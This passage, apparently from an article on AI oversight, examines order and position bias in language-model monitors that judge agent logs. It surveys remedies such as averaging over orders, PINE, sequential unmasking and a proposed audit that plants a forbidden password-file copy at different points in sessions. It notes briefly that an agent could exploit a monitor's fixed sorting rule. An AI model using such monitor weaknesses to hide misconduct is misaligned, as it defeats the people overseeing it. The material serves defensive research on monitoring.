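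Video allows a similar change. If software normally samples frames at 0, 10 and 20 seconds, a second pass could sample them at 5, 15 and 25. The two passes would capture 40 percent of two-second events, compared with 20 percent for one pass.

### Asking at once

A survey researcher who worries that people will forget an experience can ask about it soon afterwards instead of at the end of the month. The equivalent for an overseer is to question the model right after each segment. Martin and Roger's results with repeated checks support this.

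Step-by-step judgment can create order effects of its own, in people and perhaps in models. A developer could therefore separate collecting facts from judging them. After each segment, a fresh prompt would ask only for facts, such as which files the agent changed and who had allowed it. The final judge would give a verdict at the end, after seeing the list of facts but no interim verdicts.

This should make a single verdict less likely to miss a fact buried in a long record, and make detection more even across many records. The final judge could still give too much weight to the first or last fact on the list. Yang and colleagues tested a ledger that works in much the same way.

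### The cost of averaging over orders

Four documents can be ordered in 24 ways (4 × 3 × 2 × 1, written 4!), and ten can be ordered in 3,628,800. In the third theorem of *Bias by Necessity*, Wu and colleagues state that removing order effects exactly by averaging takes all n! orders. This holds in the general case, where a document's influence can depend on everything that came before it, but if influence depends only on position, the n orders of the Latin square are enough.

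A random sample of orders gives an approximate answer. If *k* is the number of orders sampled, the typical error of the average is at most:

error ≤ 0.5 / √k

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 therefore takes 100 orders, and keeping it to 0.01 takes 2,500. The 0.5 is the standard deviation in the worst case, where the model is certain of guilt in half the orders and certain of innocence in the other half. If the standard deviation across orders is 0.1, four orders are enough to reduce the error to 0.05.

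This error is the distance from the average over all orders, which may itself be wrong. In the Latin square example, averaging over all 24 orders would still leave the monitor's estimate about five points below the correct probability.

Reading every record in a hundred different orders would be far too expensive for most companies. A developer might read every record in one order and reread only those near the threshold in other orders. But this would miss a harmful record that scores so low on the first reading that it never gets a second.

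Estimating the bias once and subtracting it takes less computation. *Bits or permutations?* describes PriDe, a method that reorders the options on a few test questions, estimates how much the model favors each label, and uses that estimate to correct the model's later answers. The correction depends on the estimate's accuracy, and judge models' biases change from task to task, so a developer would have to repeat the estimate for each kind of record.

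### Reordering a rubric

The rubric experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much averaging scores over a few orders can help. They compared ten balanced orders of a five-point rubric with ten random orders and ten runs in the usual order, and measured how closely the average scores matched human ratings.

| Method | Runs per item | Share of the improvement from ten balanced orders |
|---|---|---|
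| Usual order | 1 | 0% |
| Usual order, repeated | 10 | 8% |
| Three balanced orders | 3 | 70% |
| Five balanced orders | 5 | 87% |
| Ten balanced orders | 10 | 100% |

Balanced and random orders did not differ significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, so a developer can shuffle the rubric a few times instead of balancing the orders exactly.

The improvement was modest. Balanced orders beat the repeated usual order in 8 of the 12 combinations, mainly for judges with a strong bias, and were never significantly worse. The largest gain in correlation with human ratings was 0.083, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the gain may come from the finer scores that averaging produces. The percentages may not hold for a frontier model judging an agent's conduct.

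### One fixed order

Some developers may be tempted to sort the material instead, for example alphabetically by file name. The model would then receive the same prompt whatever order the documents arrived in, and at temperature zero it would nearly always return the same verdict.

Sorting makes the output repeatable but leaves the bias in place. If software always puts the complaint before the colleague's statement, the half-weight monitor will report 74 percent every time, seven points too high. A swap test on the whole system would show perfect consistency, because the software would undo each swap before the input reached the model. To find the bias, a researcher has to test the model without the sorting step.

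Fixed sorting can also increase the monitor's average error because it makes all the errors favor the same kind of document. Under random order, the errors go in both directions and partly cancel. An agent that learned the sorting rule could exploit it.

Chronological order is better when the sequence of events matters, since it makes the history easier to follow. It still needs the same test, because a monitor with a recency effect would give too much weight to whatever happened last.

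### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have developed a fixed order for reviewing evidence, intended to reduce bias and make reviews consistent. Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka proposed the current version, Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, in 2021. An examiner starts with the evidence itself, records an opinion, and only then receives other information in a planned sequence.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the method into a worksheet. It rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

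- biasing power, or how strongly it pushes the examiner toward a conclusion
- subjectivity, or how many ways a reader could interpret it
- irrelevance to the task

Information rated low for biasing power and irrelevance comes first. A sample from the crime scene scores 1 for both. A suspect's confession scores 5 for both, because it doesn't help a handwriting examiner tell whether two signatures match but may lead the examiner to see a match.

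The worksheet also records what the examiner knew at each point, and a second examiner checks the result without knowing the first one's conclusion. When the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, the examiners who verified the match already knew what the first examiner had decided.

An AI version could work in four steps:

1. The model reads the agent's commands, their results and the permissions in force, all in their original order, and lists what the agent did.
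2. It reads the agent's own explanation and records any change to its assessment.
3. It receives earlier flags and other reviewers' opinions, if it needs them at all.
4. A second model, in a fresh prompt, checks the record without seeing the first verdict.

Permissions belong in the first step because they determine whether an act was allowed. The fourth step is hard to carry out in a layered system because a model that receives only flagged cases can infer the first verdict even if nobody states it. The developer would have to mix in some unflagged cases.

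Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on AI overseers, and the evidence on people is discouraging. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people to assess the risk that a man convicted of rape would offend again. Most had no experience of such work. They used a standard risk scale, which rated his risk as below average, and then said how closely they would follow its result. One group saw only the relevant facts. A second also saw irrelevant facts before using the scale, and a third saw them afterwards.

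The irrelevant facts led people to depart from the scale, and showing those facts later did not help. The data were 6.45 times as likely with no order effect as with one.

Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected that the full method would exclude irrelevant facts altogether, and that real examiners don't receive the correct score partway through, as these participants did. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) explain that psychologists assessing risk often can't avoid irrelevant facts. They agree that their experiment tested only the sequence, and that the rest of the method still needs testing with experts. Developers can exclude such facts more easily than psychologists can, because software can leave irrelevant text out of a prompt.

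Someone still has to choose the order of the evidence. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, 52 legal psychologists chose an order for reviewing a child's recorded interview, its transcript and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would start with the transcript, then the recording, then the suspect's statement, while 16 would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Some called the recording the most accurate evidence, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. A 2026 review, *Decision-making at the crime scene*, also finds it unclear how investigators could apply the method in practice.

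With this method, the model also gives an opinion before seeing all the evidence, which could strengthen recency effects or anchor the final verdict. Asking the model to list facts in the first step, as above, may lower that risk.

### Models that ignore document order

Averaging changes the input and leaves the model as it is. A developer with access to the model's internals can instead change how the model processes the input. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PINE, a method that does this without further training.

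PINE lets each document draw on all the others, including those that come later in the prompt, but keeps the normal word order within each document. It then scores how relevant the documents are to one another without using their positions and treats the most relevant ones as the closest. It repeats this in every layer. Wang and colleagues prove that the output can't depend on the original document order, since no step uses it.

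PINE was tested on judges that picked the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on reasoning questions for six of the models tested. The average column is the mean of the two columns before it.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
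| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gains 8 to 10 points over random order in most cases. But if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, accuracy under random order should be close to the average of the two fixed orders. For four of the models it is lower than in either fixed order, which suggests a problem with the random-order baseline. Compared with the average, PINE gained less than half a point for Llama 3 8B and about 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B, and it lost about 7 for Qwen 1.5 72B.

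PINE helped less with several documents. When Llama 3 70B had to find an answer in one of 10 documents, PINE scored 1.2 points higher on average than ordinary reading, but it scored 2.0 points lower with 20 documents. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary reading with two answers and eight times as long with 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimized the code.

An output that ignores order can still be biased in other ways. An early version of PINE added up relevance scores instead of averaging them, and the model began to favor long documents. PINE would also do little for a single long log, because the developer would have to treat the whole log as one document to preserve the sequence of events, and any position bias within it would remain.

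Newer designs may need less computation. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes InvariRank, which ranks films and books for recommendation in one pass and gives almost the same ranking whatever order they are listed in. Its ranking quality was competitive with other methods on two small models, but recommending films is a very different task from judging misconduct.

### Telling a model to ignore the order

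An instruction is easy to add, but it hardly changed the bias in Xu and colleagues' rubric experiment. Having judges score an answer again after seeing their first score reduced the bias by 6 percent. Giving them two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34 percent, the largest effect of any prompt tested. Rewriting the list of scores as prose increased the bias by 21 percent.

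Telling models to avoid position bias can backfire. In tests by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), this instruction increased models' preference for the second option by over 5 percentage points when the options were labeled (A) and (B). The same instruction had different effects with other labels.

pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, an archived test from 2025, included a prompt that told models not to default to the first writing sample they read. Fifteen model configurations compared 190 pairs in both orders and chose the same winner both times in 82 to 94 percent of them. Eleven of the 15 picked the second sample more often than the first. The warning may have caused this, but the results can't isolate its effect because the test's other prompts differed in other ways too. A proper test would run the same prompt with and without the warning.

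People have similar trouble following such instructions. Oberlader and Verschuere cite an analysis of studies totaling 8,474 participants, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when jurors were told to disregard it.

### A position audit

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, they can test whether an event's position affects a monitor's judgment by placing the same event at different points in otherwise identical records. The audit below is a proposal, but researchers have already used its main parts. Li and colleagues moved the correct answer through each position in turn, and Martin and Roger inserted harmful actions into real coding sessions.

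The developer starts with 200 harmless sessions of 2,000 steps each. Software inserts a plainly forbidden act into each session, such as copying a password file to a public folder, along with any context needed to judge it. It makes three versions of each session, with the act near step 100, 1,000 or 1,900. The total length stays the same, the timestamps stay consistent, and no later step depends on the act. The monitor judges every version in a fresh prompt with its normal settings, and also judges the 200 original sessions to measure false alarms.

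The number of records depends on the smallest drop in detection that the developer wants to find. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent, the usual approximation is:

records per position = 7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The factor 7.85 combines two conventional choices. If position makes no difference, the test will wrongly report one 5 percent of the time. If detection falls by 10 points, the test will find the fall 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). Finding a fall from 90 to 85 percent would take about 680 records per position.

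Suppose the audit produces these results:

| Position of the act | Records flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Middle | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Late | 176 of 200 | 88% |
| No harmful act | 2 of 200 | 1% |

If we treat the groups as independent, the gap between early and middle is 10 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 17, so the monitor very probably does worse in the middle. The gap between early and late is 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, which doesn't show that the monitor is equally good at both ends. The 2 false positives in 200 harmless records are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent. Measuring that rate well would take thousands of harmless records.

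Comparing all three pairs of positions makes a false result more likely, and correcting for that raises the required sample size to about 260 records per position. Using the same sessions at every position lowers it, because each session serves as its own comparison. If the verdict differs between two positions in only 15 percent of sessions, about 115 sessions are enough for one comparison. Running the monitor several times on each record helps measure random variation but doesn't replace having more sessions.

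The act must also be neither too easy nor too hard to detect. *Bits or permutations?* cites tests by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60 and 95 percent. A monitor that catches a copied password file 99 percent of the time at every point in a session may still miss subtler acts in the middle, so the audit should include several kinds of act and report the results for each separately.

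For each miss, the developer can then ask the model directly whether the agent copied the file, to help separate acts the model overlooked from acts it excused. If most of the misses in the middle are oversights, overlapping windows are worth trying. Running the same 800 records through the changed monitor would show whether the windows close the gap and how many false alarms they add.
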